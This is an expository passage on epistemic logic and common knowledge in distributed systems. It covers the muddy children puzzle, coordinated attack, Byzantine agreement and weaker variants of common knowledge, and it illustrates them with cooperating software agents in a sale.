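Before the father speaks, the shortest path from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0) has three steps, because each step changes one child's forehead. So E² m holds and E³ m fails. In general, with k muddy children the world without mud is k steps away, so before the announcement E^(k−1) m holds and E^k m does not.

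Halpern and Moses leave it to the reader to check that E^k m is enough. With three muddy children, E³ m implies that Alice knows that Bob knows that Carol knows m. Alice can reason that if she were clean, Bob would see mud only on Carol. Bob would then know that if he were clean too, Carol would see no mud and, knowing m, would say yes to the first question. After Carol said no, he would say yes to the second question. He did not, so Alice must be muddy. This argument uses only three layers of knowledge of m. With two, Alice could not rule out that Bob thought Carol might have said no to the first question because she didn't know m.

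The father's public statement makes m common knowledge, which is more than the children need. Telling each child m in secret would have been useless. But with two muddy children, he could have privately told each one that m was true and that he was telling the other. That gives E² m, which is enough for two muddy children but not for three.

### Acting in order

In the muddy children puzzle, Alice and Bob must each know what the other knows. Agents that commit to act in sequence need only a one-way chain of knowledge, since the buyer's agent can pay without knowing whether the seller's agent will ever learn of the payment.

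Moses makes this exact in a theorem about agents 1 to k, each of which has one action to perform. Agent j may act only if agent j − 1 has already acted or is acting at that moment. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- each agent's local state determines whether it acts;
- each agent remembers having acted;
- the first action has a precondition ψ that stays true once it is true.

Then whenever agent j acts, the following must hold:

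K_j K_(j−1) ... K_1 ψ.

The proof applies the knowledge-of-preconditions principle once per agent, as in the example of approval, payment and shipping. Each agent must know that the previous agent has acted, and the previous agent could act only once its own chain was complete.

This chain is necessary but not always sufficient. Suppose a warehouse's agent learns of a payment but waits a day before it releases the goods. A courier's agent may know at once that the warehouse's agent knows of the payment, and still arrive too early. This cannot happen if every agent acts as soon as its own chain is complete. The courier's agent cannot know that the warehouse's agent knows until the warehouse's agent does know, so it cannot act first. Moses adds that, for a given pattern of messages, no correct protocol could let any of the agents act sooner.

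### How the chain forms, with and without clocks

Suppose a buyer's agent pays when its user approves a purchase. The warehouse's agent releases the goods as soon as it learns of the payment. The courier's agent then collects and delivers them, and must pay a fee if its van arrives before the release. By the theorem, when the van collects the goods, the courier's agent must know that the warehouse's agent knows that the buyer's agent knows of the approval.

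If the agents have no clocks and messages can take any length of time, they can get this knowledge only through a chain of messages that passes through the agents in the order of the sequence, possibly by way of others. Moses cites a 1986 proof of this by Chandy and Misra. In the example, a message has to go from the buyer's agent to the warehouse's agent, and from there another has to go to the courier's agent. A message directly from the buyer's agent to the courier's agent is not enough, because the courier's agent cannot tell whether the warehouse's agent has heard yet.

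Clocks and limits on delivery times allow other routes. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) works through a case with a bank deposit, the release of a frozen account and a cheque. Its timings also fit the sale, with hours in place of days. The buyer's agent pays at hour 0 and immediately tells the other two agents. Its messages take at most 10 hours to reach the warehouse's agent and 12 to reach the courier's. This time they take 2 and 4 hours, so the warehouse's agent releases the goods at hour 2.

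At hour 4, the courier's agent knows about the payment and the goods are in fact ready, but as far as it can tell, the message to the warehouse's agent may still be on its way. By hour 10, the time limit for that message has passed. The courier's agent therefore knows that the warehouse's agent knows about the payment, and it can safely collect the goods without having heard from the warehouse's agent. The warehouse's agent does not yet know that the courier's agent has heard about the payment, because that message could have taken 12 hours, so the payment is not common knowledge.

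A fourth agent can shorten the wait. Suppose the buyer's agent also tells the marketplace operator's agent, which hears at hour 3 and forwards the news to the other two. The forwarded message takes at most 4 hours to reach the warehouse's agent, so when the courier's agent receives its copy at hour 8, it knows that the warehouse's agent heard by hour 7. The courier's agent can then collect the goods two hours earlier than before.

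An agent can also learn from a message that does not arrive. Suppose the operator's agent sends the courier's agent a message every hour until it hears of a payment, and these messages take at most 5 hours. At hour 2 it hears of a payment, stops sending these messages and informs the warehouse's agent in a message guaranteed to arrive by hour 6. By hour 7, the courier's agent has not received the message due from hour 2. It now knows that the operator's agent heard of the payment at hour 2 and that the warehouse's agent has heard too, so it can collect the goods. This works only if every message arrives within its limit. If the network can lose messages, the missing one may simply have been lost, and the van may make the trip for no reason.

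Ben-Zvi calls the general pattern a centipede. Its body is a chain of influence from the triggering event to the last agent. Each link in the body is a message, a wait by one agent, or a message whose absence the receiver notices. Each agent in between has a leg, which starts at a point on the body where a message sent to that agent is certain to arrive by the time the last agent acts. In the version where the courier's agent acts at hour 8, the body runs from the buyer's agent at hour 0, through the operator's agent at hour 3, to the courier's agent. The leg runs from the operator's agent at hour 3 to the warehouse's agent, which the message is certain to reach by hour 7.

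Ben-Zvi proves that if agents can guarantee an ordered response to an event that none of them could predict, every run in which the event occurs contains a centipede. The event has to be unpredictable because if everyone had known in advance that the payment would come at hour 0, the agents could have followed a timetable. A centipede is also enough to produce the nested knowledge if the agents constantly send each other everything they know. Without limits on delivery times, a centipede is just an ordinary chain of messages.

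The courier's agent may also need to know what the warehouse's agent *will* know. If the van takes an hour to reach the warehouse, it can leave at hour 9, provided that the courier's agent knows then that the warehouse's agent will have heard by hour 10. Ben-Zvi and Moses (2012), in *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination*, attach a time to each agent's knowledge to express this:

K_(courier, 9) K_(warehouse, 10) paid.

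Their theorems cover sequences like this one, where an agent must act before the agent whose knowledge it relies on has acquired that knowledge.

### Knowing how the others decide

Besides messages and clocks, the courier's agent relied on knowing that the warehouse's agent releases goods as soon as it learns of a payment. Alice could learn something from Bob's no only because she knew that he would have said yes if he could. The theorems above assume such knowledge, because the set of possible runs already reflects the agents' programs. An agent may lack this knowledge when it deals with a stranger's agent.

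*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) presents a logic for representing who knows whose strategy. The paper applies it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players must build stacks that start with a 1 and continue with a 2, and they may give each other only a few hints. In a simplified position, player a moves first, then b, then c. Player a sees that b has a 1 and c has a 2.

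Player a could tell b about the 1, and b would play it. But a can do better by telling c about the 2 instead, a move called the finesse. If b understands why a would point out a 2 that c cannot play yet, b infers that the missing 1 must be in b's own hand and plays it. Then c plays the 2, so one hint produces two good plays.

In the model, a's strategy is to tell c about the 2 if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that b has no 1. What the hint achieves depends on who knows this strategy:

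| Who knows a's strategy | Does the hint to c show b the 1? | Does a know beforehand that it will? |
|---|---|---|
| b does not know it | No | No |
| b knows it, but a does not know that b does | Yes | No |
| a knows that b knows it | Yes | Yes |

If b does not know the strategy, b must consider it possible that a would have given c the same hint anyway. In the middle row, the finesse would work, but a cannot tell this position from one where b does not know the strategy and the hint is wasted. Player a can therefore safely make the move only in the last row. The same applies to an AI agent that publishes the rule it follows. Other agents that have read the rule can draw conclusions from what the agent does, but the agent can rely on this only if it knows that they have read the rule.

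Sierra Miranda and Studer also consider binary consensus, in which two agents each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of their starting values. They count the agents as agreeing on a value only if it is common knowledge between them. Agents a and b have exchanged their values over a reliable channel, so it is common knowledge that one has 0 and the other has 1. Agent a's strategy is to choose the smaller value, though it could have been to choose the larger, and a does not announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that a's choice of 0 is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is.

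Let p stand for "a has chosen 0". If b does not know a's strategy, b considers it possible that a chose 1, so b does not know p. If b knows the strategy but a does not know that b does, a considers it possible that b does not know p, so K_a K_b p fails. The proof repeats this step to show that if the agents' knowledge of the strategy fails at any level, their knowledge of p fails at the same level. So if the strategy is not common knowledge, neither is p. Conversely, if the strategy is common knowledge, a follows it in every situation reachable in any number of steps, so p is true in all of them and is therefore common knowledge.

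The conclusion that consensus requires common knowledge of strategies depends on the setup of the problem. The usual definition of consensus requires only that the agents end up with the same value, not that the value be common knowledge. The conclusion also depends on agent a not announcing its choice. If a announced it over the reliable channel, p would become common knowledge even if b had no idea how a had chosen.

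### How people respond to the different levels

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested in 2014 whether people distinguish these levels when cooperation is risky. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a report on a talk by Pinker, describes one of the set-ups. Participants imagined that they were bakers. They could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if their price was high enough. The experimenters varied how the news of the price arrived:

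| Condition | What the baker knows about the price | Share who made buns |
|---|---|---|
| Private: a messenger tells the baker the price | The baker knows it, but has no sign that the butcher does | About 10% |
| Second-level: the messenger also tells the butcher, who does not know that the baker has heard | The baker knows that the butcher knows it | Just under half |
| Third-level: the messenger also tells the butcher that he will inform the baker | The baker knows that the butcher knows that the baker knows it | Just under half |
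| Common: a loudspeaker announces the price | Both hear it and know that the other does | About 90% |

The loudspeaker made a large difference, but moving from second-level to third-level knowledge made almost none. Careful reasoning about the butcher would have produced a larger difference between those two levels. In the second-level condition, the butcher knows the price but has no sign that the baker does. A baker with private knowledge is in the same position, and only about 10 percent of those bakers took the risk. In the third-level condition, the butcher is in the position of a baker with second-level knowledge, and nearly half of those bakers took it. If butchers behave as bakers do, the baker's risk is much more likely to succeed in the third-level condition.

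The results fit the idea that people treat common knowledge as a category of its own rather than working through the levels one by one. They do not show whether people infer the levels from a public event at all. Coordination does not always require such inference, since corals release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon without reasoning about what other corals know.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked people who knew what in various scenarios. In one, two neighbours see a car crash in each other's presence. In public cases like this, participants were on average 87.7 percent confident that the people in the scenario knew of the event. Their confidence fell to 76.2 percent for two levels of knowledge about knowledge, but was still 72.5 percent for six. In a further study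 with videos, 89.5 percent of participants who saw a public event accepted a statement with 18 levels, more than anyone could follow. People seem to infer from a public event that the levels continue without end.

Some participants also made the inference when they should not have. When the videos showed two security guards each seeing a coffee spill without knowing that the other had seen it, 17.5 percent of participants still accepted the statement with 18 levels. Such mistakes may help explain why nearly half of the bakers took the risk in the second-level condition, where the butcher had no reason to expect any buns.

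## Common knowledge and acting at the same moment

People who see a public event seem to grasp, without working through the levels, that everyone knows of it, and the mathematics of common knowledge allows the same shortcut. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Friedell published the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, the year of Lewis's book. The game theorist Robert Aumann independently gave another definition in 1976.

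Halpern and Moses treat the definition of common knowledge that avoids an infinite list as an equation to be solved, in which X stands for a state that the group may be in:

X ↔ E_G(φ ∧ X).

In the muddy children puzzle, φ is "at least one child is muddy" and X is the state the children are in after the father tells them φ. Each child only has to remember that the father said φ to all of them together, so a finite agent can have common knowledge without thinking infinitely many thoughts.

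The equation has several solutions. Any statement that is never true is a solution, because nobody can know a falsehood and so both sides are false everywhere. Common knowledge of φ together with some further fact, such as the time of day, is another. Common knowledge of φ alone is the weakest solution, so all the others imply it. It is called the greatest fixed point because it holds at the most points.

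In *Three views of common knowledge*, Barwise compares the fixed-point equation, the infinite list and a third account based on an environment that the members share. He shows that no two are equivalent in general, and considers the fixed point the best analysis of the everyday notion. In the model of runs and local states, however, the equation and the list are equivalent, so a proof can use whichever is easier.

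The equation also shows that all members must gain common knowledge at the same time. If φ is common knowledge, every member knows that it is. Conversely, if even one member knows that φ is common knowledge, then it is, because agents can know only what is true. Each member's local state therefore determines whether φ is common knowledge, so when φ becomes common knowledge, every member's local state must change at the same instant.

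### The coordinated attack problem

Halpern and Moses apply this to a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. General A wants to arrange an attack for the next day, and neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost or captured. On this night, every trip succeeds.

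General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. A does not know that B has the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows of the plan, but B does not know that the acknowledgement arrived. B knows that A would not attack without the acknowledgement, so A must confirm receiving it, and the same problem arises for A's confirmation. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and whoever sent the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived.

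This shows only that exchanging acknowledgements does not work. Halpern and Moses rule out every other protocol too. They first show that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge, and then that messengers who may fail cannot make it common knowledge.

For the first part, let ψ be "both generals are attacking". Assume that each general's local state determines whether he attacks, and that the protocol is correct, so neither general attacks alone.

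1. Because the protocol is correct, ψ is true whenever either general attacks, so ψ is a precondition of each general's attack.
2. By the knowledge-of-preconditions principle, each general therefore knows ψ whenever he attacks.
3. So whenever ψ is true, both generals know it. An event that everyone knows of whenever it occurs is common knowledge whenever it occurs, so ψ is common knowledge.

The second part concerns networks in which communication is "not guaranteed". Halpern and Moses use this term when two conditions hold:

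- at any moment, it is possible that no message will ever arrive again;
- an agent that has received nothing for some time cannot rule out that the other agents have received nothing in that time either.

Their theorem compares any run r with a silent run, which has the same starting conditions and clock readings but no messages received by time t. A fact is common knowledge at time t in r if and only if it is common knowledge at time t in the silent run.

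The proof removes the delivered messages one at a time, starting with the last. Suppose that the last message to arrive before t went to B. A has received nothing since then, so A cannot rule out a run in which B never got that message. A has the same local state at time t in both runs, so φ is common knowledge in both or in neither. The new run has at least one delivery fewer. Repeating the step removes every delivery and ends at the silent run. If three messages have arrived, the first and third of them at B's camp, the runs form this chain:

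```
3 arrived ---A--- 2 arrived ---B--- 1 arrived ---A--- 0 arrived
```

The generals had no plan to attack before they began to communicate, so they do not attack in the silent run. This makes ψ false in that run, so it is not common knowledge there, and by the theorem it is not common knowledge in any other run. Since the generals can attack only if ψ is common knowledge, they never attack under any correct protocol, even when every messenger gets through.

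No value of k makes E^k enough for a simultaneous attack, even though the generals can reach E^k of many facts for any k if enough messages arrive. In the muddy children puzzle, by contrast, E^k was enough for k muddy children.

### What silence still allows

The theorem does not rule out common knowledge that needs no messages. If all agents can see the same clock, at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock. Two generals who agreed, before they parted, to attack at dawn could do so without sending a messenger. Similarly, engineers can set several servers to switch to a new encryption key at midnight, and the servers will switch together however bad the network is.

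Over a lossy network, the servers can carry out a switch fixed in advance, but they cannot safely make it depend on something that one of them learns later. Suppose one server detects at 11 o'clock that the new key is faulty and tries to call off the switch. The others would have to keep the old key in exactly the runs where that server keeps it, so at midnight it would have to be common knowledge that nobody is switching. The servers do switch in the silent run, so by the theorem that can never be common knowledge.

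### Attacking sooner or later

The generals might instead require only that if either attacks, the other will eventually attack. Halpern and Moses prove that this is impossible too. Their proof uses a weaker variant of common knowledge, but one can also prove the result directly by removing messages.

Suppose a protocol meets this requirement and the generals attack in some of its runs. Among those runs, choose one in which the fewest messages had arrived by the time both had attacked. At least one message must have arrived, since otherwise both generals would have had the same local states as in the silent run and would not have attacked. Say the last of these messages went to B. A cannot rule out a run in which that message was lost and no message ever arrived again. A still attacks in that run, so B must eventually attack too. Both have then attacked after fewer deliveries than in the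 chosen run, which contradicts the choice of that run.

This result matters for the sale between the buyer's agent and the seller's agent, because an all-or-nothing agreement does not require them to complete at the same moment. If they have to arrange the sale over a link that may fail permanently, a protocol that ever lets either agent complete the sale cannot guarantee that the other will too. The proof depends on messages being lost permanently, so it does not apply to a network that eventually delivers every message. It also leaves room for protocols under which the other agent follows with high probability, and Halpern and Moses note that these exist under suitable assumptions about the chance of delivery.

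### Why reliable delivery is not enough

Guaranteed delivery does little to help agents act simultaneously if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. At any given time, a message may still be on its way, so an agent that has heard nothing cannot tell whether the others have heard anything. The proof for lossy networks relies only on this kind of uncertainty, so the same theorem holds here. No fact becomes common knowledge by time t unless it would have done so even if no messages had arrived by then.

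A limit on delivery times does not solve the problem by itself. Halpern and Moses show this with two processors, R2 and D2. R2 sends D2 a message, which arrives either at once or after exactly 10 milliseconds. Both processors know this and have accurate clocks, but the message has no timestamp.

Suppose that R2 sends the message at time 0. In the graph of possible runs, the first number is the time in milliseconds when R2 sends the message and the second is the time when D2 receives it:

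```
(0,0) ---R2--- (0,10) ---D2--- (10,10) ---R2--- (10,20) ---D2--- (20,20) ---R2--- (20,30) ---D2--- (30,30) ...
```

R2 knows when it sent the message but not how long delivery took, so it cannot tell (0,0) from (0,10). D2 knows when the message arrived but not when R2 sent it, so it cannot tell (0,10) from (10,10). The chain never ends, because R2 could have sent the message at any later time.

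At 25 milliseconds, six steps lead from (0,0) to (30,30), a run in which R2 has not yet sent anything. So "R2 has sent the message" is not common knowledge at that time. Waiting makes the path longer, but it never removes it:

| Time since R2 sent the message | What becomes true at that time |
|---|---|
| 10 ms | R2 knows that D2 knows of the message |
| 20 ms | R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows of it |
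| 10k ms | "R2 knows that D2 knows" holds k times over |

After an hour, "R2 knows that D2 knows" can be nested 360,000 times and still be true, but the message is not yet common knowledge. On a faster network, where the delay is either 0 or 1 millisecond, the levels would build up ten times as fast but would still never all hold at once.

### Temporal imprecision

The delay in this example has only two possible values, but in practice delays vary over a range, and nobody knows exactly when each processor started. Halpern and Moses define a system with *temporal imprecision* to cover such cases. In such a system, everything one agent has experienced could have happened very slightly later without changing any other agent's experience. They argue that practically every real system is like this, although the uncertainty may be tiny.

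They proved that in a system with temporal imprecision, a fact is common knowledge at time t of a run if and only if it was common knowledge at time 0 of that run. So agents in such a system can neither gain nor lose common knowledge, whatever messages they exchange.

To see why, take a run r at time t. By assumption, there is another run r′ in which agent 1's experiences all came a small amount δ later and agent 2 noticed no difference. This gives two links:

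```
(r, t) ---agent 2--- (r', t) ---agent 1--- (r, t − δ)
```

Agent 2 has the same local state at time t in both runs. Agent 1, which is running late in r′, has the same local state at t in r′ as at t − δ in r. Two steps therefore lead from time t in r to time t − δ in r. Halpern and Moses show that enough such steps lead back to time 0. Each step joins two points at which some agent has the same local state, so φ is common knowledge at both points or at neither. Therefore, φ is common knowledge at time t in r only if it was at time 0.

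Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to people too. The muddy children do not all take in their father's words at precisely the same instant, so his statement never quite becomes common knowledge among them. People and computers still coordinate every day because, as Halpern and Moses point out, few tasks need perfect simultaneity. Agents that only have to act within a few milliseconds of each other can use weaker, timed variants of common knowledge. It can also be safe to treat a system as if its agents acted simultaneously, provided that they never observe anything that contradicts this.

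### Exact delays and dated messages

Common knowledge is attainable even when messages are delayed, as long as nobody is uncertain about the timing. If R2's message always took exactly 10 milliseconds, both processors would know at 10 milliseconds that it had arrived, and each would know that the other knew. The message would be common knowledge at that moment.

A shared clock also works if the message carries a timestamp. Suppose R2 writes "sent at time 0" in its message, which still takes either 0 or 10 milliseconds to arrive. Once D2 reads the timestamp, it can rule out that R2 sent the message at time 10. The chain of runs shrinks to its first two members, (0,0) and (0,10), and in both D2 has the message by time 10. From then on, it is common knowledge that R2 sent it. D2 knows how long delivery took and R2 does not, but nothing they do depends on that.

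The servers could use this method to switch keys at a time that nobody fixed in advance. Suppose every message arrives within one second and the operator's agent sends all the servers the instruction "Sent at 12:00:00; switch at 12:00:05." The servers have common knowledge of the instruction from 12:00:01 and can switch together four seconds later. But if the network may lose the instruction, the timestamp doesn't help, because the theorem about the generals holds even if their clocks are perfectly synchronised.

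### Deciding together when some agents may crash

Agents may fail even when the network delivers every message on time. Computer scientists study this problem in a model where n agents work in rounds and at most t of them may crash. In each round, every agent sends messages to all the others, and these arrive before the next round begins. An agent that crashes partway through a round may have reached only some of the others, and it sends nothing afterwards.

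Each agent starts with a preferred value, 0 or 1. The agents that have not crashed must all decide in the same round and on the same value, and at least one agent must have started with that value. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* mentions applications to the fair release of stock market information and to the control of several actuators in an aircraft or a car. The problem is traditionally called "Byzantine", but the results here concern agents that stop sending messages, not agents that lie.

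In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (1986), Dwork and Moses used common knowledge to work out how soon the agents can decide. By the same argument as for the generals, when an agent decides on 0, the agents still running have common knowledge that they are all deciding on 0, and therefore that some agent started with 0.

*Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement* shows that it makes no difference whether the rule covers agents that are still running but will crash later. If two agents have worked properly so far, neither can tell the actual run from one in which both keep working forever. They would have to decide together in that run, so they also decide together in the actual one.

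Moses and Tuttle (1987) show in *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* that common knowledge is sufficient as well as necessary for simultaneous action. In their protocol, every agent sends everything it knows to all the others in every round. The agents decide on 0 as soon as it is common knowledge that some agent started with 0. If it is common knowledge only that some agent started with 1, they decide on 1. Common knowledge arises among all the working agents at once, so they all decide in the same round. Sending everything gives each agent at least as much information as any other protocol could, so common knowledge arises as early as possible, and no correct protocol decides sooner for any starting values and pattern of failures.

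### Why three agents need two rounds

Suppose at most one of three agents, A, B and C, may crash. A starts with 0, and B and C start with 1. In fact, no agent crashes. After the first round, every agent has seen all three values, so they all know that some agent started with 0.

They still cannot decide. B cannot rule out that A crashed during the round, after sending its message to B but before sending it to C. In that case, C would have seen only 1s. So B does not know that C knows of the 0, and even the second level of knowledge is missing.

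A second round removes this doubt. If A crashed in the first round, no further crash is possible, so C is certain to learn of the 0 from B's next message. If A did not crash in the first round, C learned of the 0 directly from A. Either way, all the agents still running have seen the same values by the end of the second round. This is true in every possible run, so it is common knowledge, and they can all decide on the smallest value they have seen.

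Researchers call a round clean if all the working agents receive messages from the same senders. After a clean round, these agents have all seen the same values. The first round in the example was clean, but B could not be sure of that. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) explains that a clean round is enough for the agents to agree on a value, but to decide simultaneously they must wait until it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred.

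Every round that is not clean uses up at least one crash. With at most t crashes, t + 1 rounds must therefore include a clean one, and everyone can work this out in advance. If only one agent might survive, n − 1 rounds are enough, because either there has been a clean round by then or nobody else is left to disagree with. This gives a waiting time of

min{t + 1, n − 1} rounds.

In a run without any crashes, no protocol can do better.

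### How crashes can speed up a decision

Dwork and Moses found that crashes can let agents decide earlier than they could if nothing went wrong. Suppose there are ten agents and up to five may crash, so the waiting time is six rounds. If five agents crash in the first round, no others can crash later, so the second round must be clean. The five survivors pool their observations in that round, find that all five crashes have already happened, and can decide at the end of it.

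To keep the agents uncertain for as long as possible, the crashes would have to be spread out, one per round. Any that come faster than this are "wasted". To measure the waste, let F_k be the largest number of crashes of which the working agents have distributed knowledge after round k. The waste is

W = the largest value of F_k − k over all rounds k, starting with F_0 − 0 = 0,

and the earliest round after which the agents can decide is

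min{t + 1, n − 1} − W.

For the ten agents, this gives:

| Crashes that the survivors could detect by pooling | Waste | Decision after round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| One in each of the first five rounds | 0 | 6 |
| Three in the first round and none later | 2 | 4 |
| Five in the first round | 4 | 2 |

The formula uses distributed knowledge because each survivor may have noticed different crashes. Once the survivors have exchanged their observations, the facts they could work out only by combining what they had all seen become common knowledge.

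Keeping track of which agents have crashed takes memory and makes messages longer. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* presents SendWaste, a protocol that needs less memory and shorter messages because agents only count the messages that fail to arrive. After each round, an agent subtracts the round number from its count for that round. It keeps the largest result it has calculated or received from others, and passes this on as its estimate of the waste.

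Suppose again that five of the ten agents crash in the first round, but each fails to reach only one survivor, a different one each time. Every survivor misses one message and calculates a waste of 1 − 1 = 0. Together the survivors have noticed all five crashes, so with the protocol of Dwork and Moses they would decide after the second round. With SendWaste, they discover the waste only in the second round, when all five crashed agents are silent. Each survivor then calculates 5 − 2 = 3, and they decide after round 6 − 3 = 3.

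The paper proves that SendWaste decides at most one round later than the best possible protocol. Its messages stay the same size however many crashes the agents have to tolerate, while those in Dwork and Moses's protocol grow with that number. The paper also proves that no protocol in which agents exchange only the same information as in SendWaste can decide earlier, so avoiding any delay would require them to exchange more information.

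### When agents cannot tell that they have common knowledge

Moses and Tuttle's method also covers other simultaneous actions, including a version of the servers' key switch usually called the distributed firing squad problem. An operator may send a start signal to some of the servers at any time. If a working server receives one, all the working servers must later switch in the same round, but if no server receives one, none may switch. In the solution, every server sends everything it knows in each round and switches once it is common knowledge that some server has received a signal. In some runs, this happens just one round after the first signal.

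For such a rule to be of use, the servers must be able to work out whether they have common knowledge. How hard this is depends on what can go wrong. Moses and Tuttle consider faulty agents that keep running but lose some of their messages:

| What faulty agents may fail to do | Testing for common knowledge |
|---|---|
| Send messages | Efficient |
| Receive messages | Trivial |
| Send or receive messages, and the receiver can tell which side was at fault | Efficient |
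| Send or receive messages, and the receiver cannot tell which side was at fault | NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem has no efficient solution method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The last case is hard because an agent can tell from a missing message that the sender or the receiver is faulty, but not which one. To find out what is common knowledge, an agent must consider which combinations of faulty agents could explain all the missing messages.

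Agents count as knowing everything that follows from their local states, so the servers may have common knowledge of the signal, and thus all the information they need to switch, without being able to work this out in time. Unless P = NP, an efficient protocol for this case must therefore switch later than the best possible protocol in some runs. Moses and Tuttle left open how early an efficient protocol could switch. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus* suggests looking for an efficient protocol that is the best among those exchanging the same limited information.

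## Common knowledge that allows for delay

Agents need common knowledge to act at exactly the same moment, and uncertain timing prevents any new fact from becoming common knowledge. This seems to imply that nobody can ever reach a new agreement, yet people and computers do so all the time. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) call this a paradox in *Common knowledge revisited*. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that because internet delays vary, no new idea raised in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. They add that even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it.

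### Acting within a window

Many agreements only require agents to act within a short time of each other. For these, Halpern and Moses define a weaker state. They start with E^ε_G φ, which holds at time t if some interval of length ε contains t and each member of G knows φ at some moment in that interval. Epsilon-common knowledge, C^ε_G φ, is then the weakest solution of

X ↔ E^ε_G(φ ∧ X),

which is the equation for common knowledge with E^ε in place of E.

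Suppose the marketplace operator broadcasts a price list that reaches every agent between 2 and 5 seconds after it is sent. An agent that receives the list knows that all the others receive it within the same 3-second window, and that each of them will then know this too. So from the first moment an agent could have the list, it is 3-second common knowledge that the operator sent it. Only the spread of arrival times matters, so the window would still be 3 seconds if the list took between 1,002 and 1,005 seconds to arrive.

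Fagin and colleagues prove that if agents always act within ε of each other, then whenever one of them acts, it is ε-common knowledge that at least one is acting. They also prove the converse, that if each agent acts when it knows that some fact is ε-common knowledge, they all act within ε of each other.

A message from processor R2 to processor D2 takes either 0 or 10 milliseconds, so the two act at most 10 milliseconds apart if R2 acts when it sends the message and D2 acts when it receives it. If R2 instead waits 5 milliseconds after sending, D2 acts either 5 milliseconds before R2 or 5 milliseconds after it, which halves the maximum gap.

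Epsilon-common knowledge of φ implies only that φ is true at some moment at most ε away, not necessarily now. If a price changes from 20 to 21 during the window, E^ε can hold for both "the price is 20" and "the price is not 20". Commitments are therefore safer when based on facts that stay true, such as "the seller's agent posted a price of 20 at noon".

Messages that may take arbitrarily long to arrive cannot produce ε-common knowledge, however large ε is. Messages over a lossy link can make a fact ε-common knowledge only if it could also become ε-common knowledge with no messages arriving. But some facts become ε-common knowledge when messages fail to arrive. In an example from Halpern and Moses, R2 and D2 have synchronised clocks, and each sends "OK" at every tick as long as all the other's messages have arrived on time. If D2 misses a message, it stops sending, and R2 notices by the next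 tick. The two can therefore commit to shutting down within one tick of each other if a message fails to arrive on time.

### Acting eventually

If the network delivers every message but sets no limit on delays, agents can still promise that if one of them acts, all of them will act at some time. The matching state is eventual common knowledge, C^◇_G φ. Here E^◇_G φ means that each member knows φ at some time in the run, and C^◇_G φ is the weakest solution of

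X ↔ E^◇_G(φ ∧ X).

Suppose the seller's agent in the sale has reserved the goods and promised to ship them when it receives an acceptance. The buyer's agent can then pay as it sends the acceptance. It doesn't know when the seller's agent will ship, but it knows that the acceptance will arrive and the goods will follow. Even this guarantee is impossible over a link that may fail permanently, as the generals' failure to arrange an attack "sooner or later" showed.

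Eventual common knowledge is stronger than the endless list "eventually everyone knows φ, eventually everyone knows that eventually everyone knows φ" and so on. Halpern and Moses show this with a run in which every messenger between the generals arrives and the acknowledgements never stop. Let φ be "General A is in favour of attacking". After k deliveries, E^k φ holds ("everyone knows" repeated k times), so every item on the list is true from the start. But φ never becomes eventual common knowledge, because all the messengers might have failed, and then General B would never have learned φ.

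With only the list, each level of knowledge arrives at some moment, but there is no moment at which all the levels have arrived, so the generals always have another acknowledgement to wait for. The equation instead requires each general to know both φ and X at some single moment, and the general could act at that moment.

### Acting at a clock reading

Agents often follow their own clocks, which may disagree slightly. Suppose the operator's agent again sends the servers the instruction "Sent at 12:00:00; switch at 12:00:05", which arrives within one second. Their clocks may now differ by up to 0.2 seconds, so each server will have the instruction by the time its own clock shows 12:00:01.2.

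Halpern and Moses call the resulting state timestamped common knowledge. E^T_G φ means that each member of G knows φ when its own clock shows T, and C^T_G φ is the weakest solution of X ↔ E^T_G(φ ∧ X). In the example, T is 12:00:01.2. The servers can commit to switching at 12:00:05 by their own clocks, and they will then switch at most 0.2 seconds apart.

How much this state is worth depends on the clocks:

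| What is certain about the clocks | What timestamped common knowledge implies |
|---|---|
| They always agree | Common knowledge when the clocks show T |
| They differ by at most ε | ε-common knowledge when any of the clocks shows T |
| Each shows T at some time | Eventual common knowledge |

The "clock" can also be a count of rounds. The protocols for agents that may crash assume that each round ends at the same moment for all agents. In a real network, rounds may end at slightly different times for different agents. The agents then have timestamped common knowledge of their decision, with "the end of round k" as the timestamp.

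### Acting as if a fact were common knowledge

Another answer to the paradox is to measure time more coarsely. If each of the muddy children takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to understand what anyone says, the father's statement never becomes common knowledge when time is measured in milliseconds. It does when time is measured in rounds of questions and answers, because all the children hear him in the same round.

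Fagin and colleagues judge the coarser description by whether the children's behaviour meets the same requirements under it as under the finer one. The small delays do not change any child's answers, as long as no child hears another's answer before giving its own and the father waits for all the answers before asking again. If the children also had to answer at exactly the same instant, the coarser description would be misleading.

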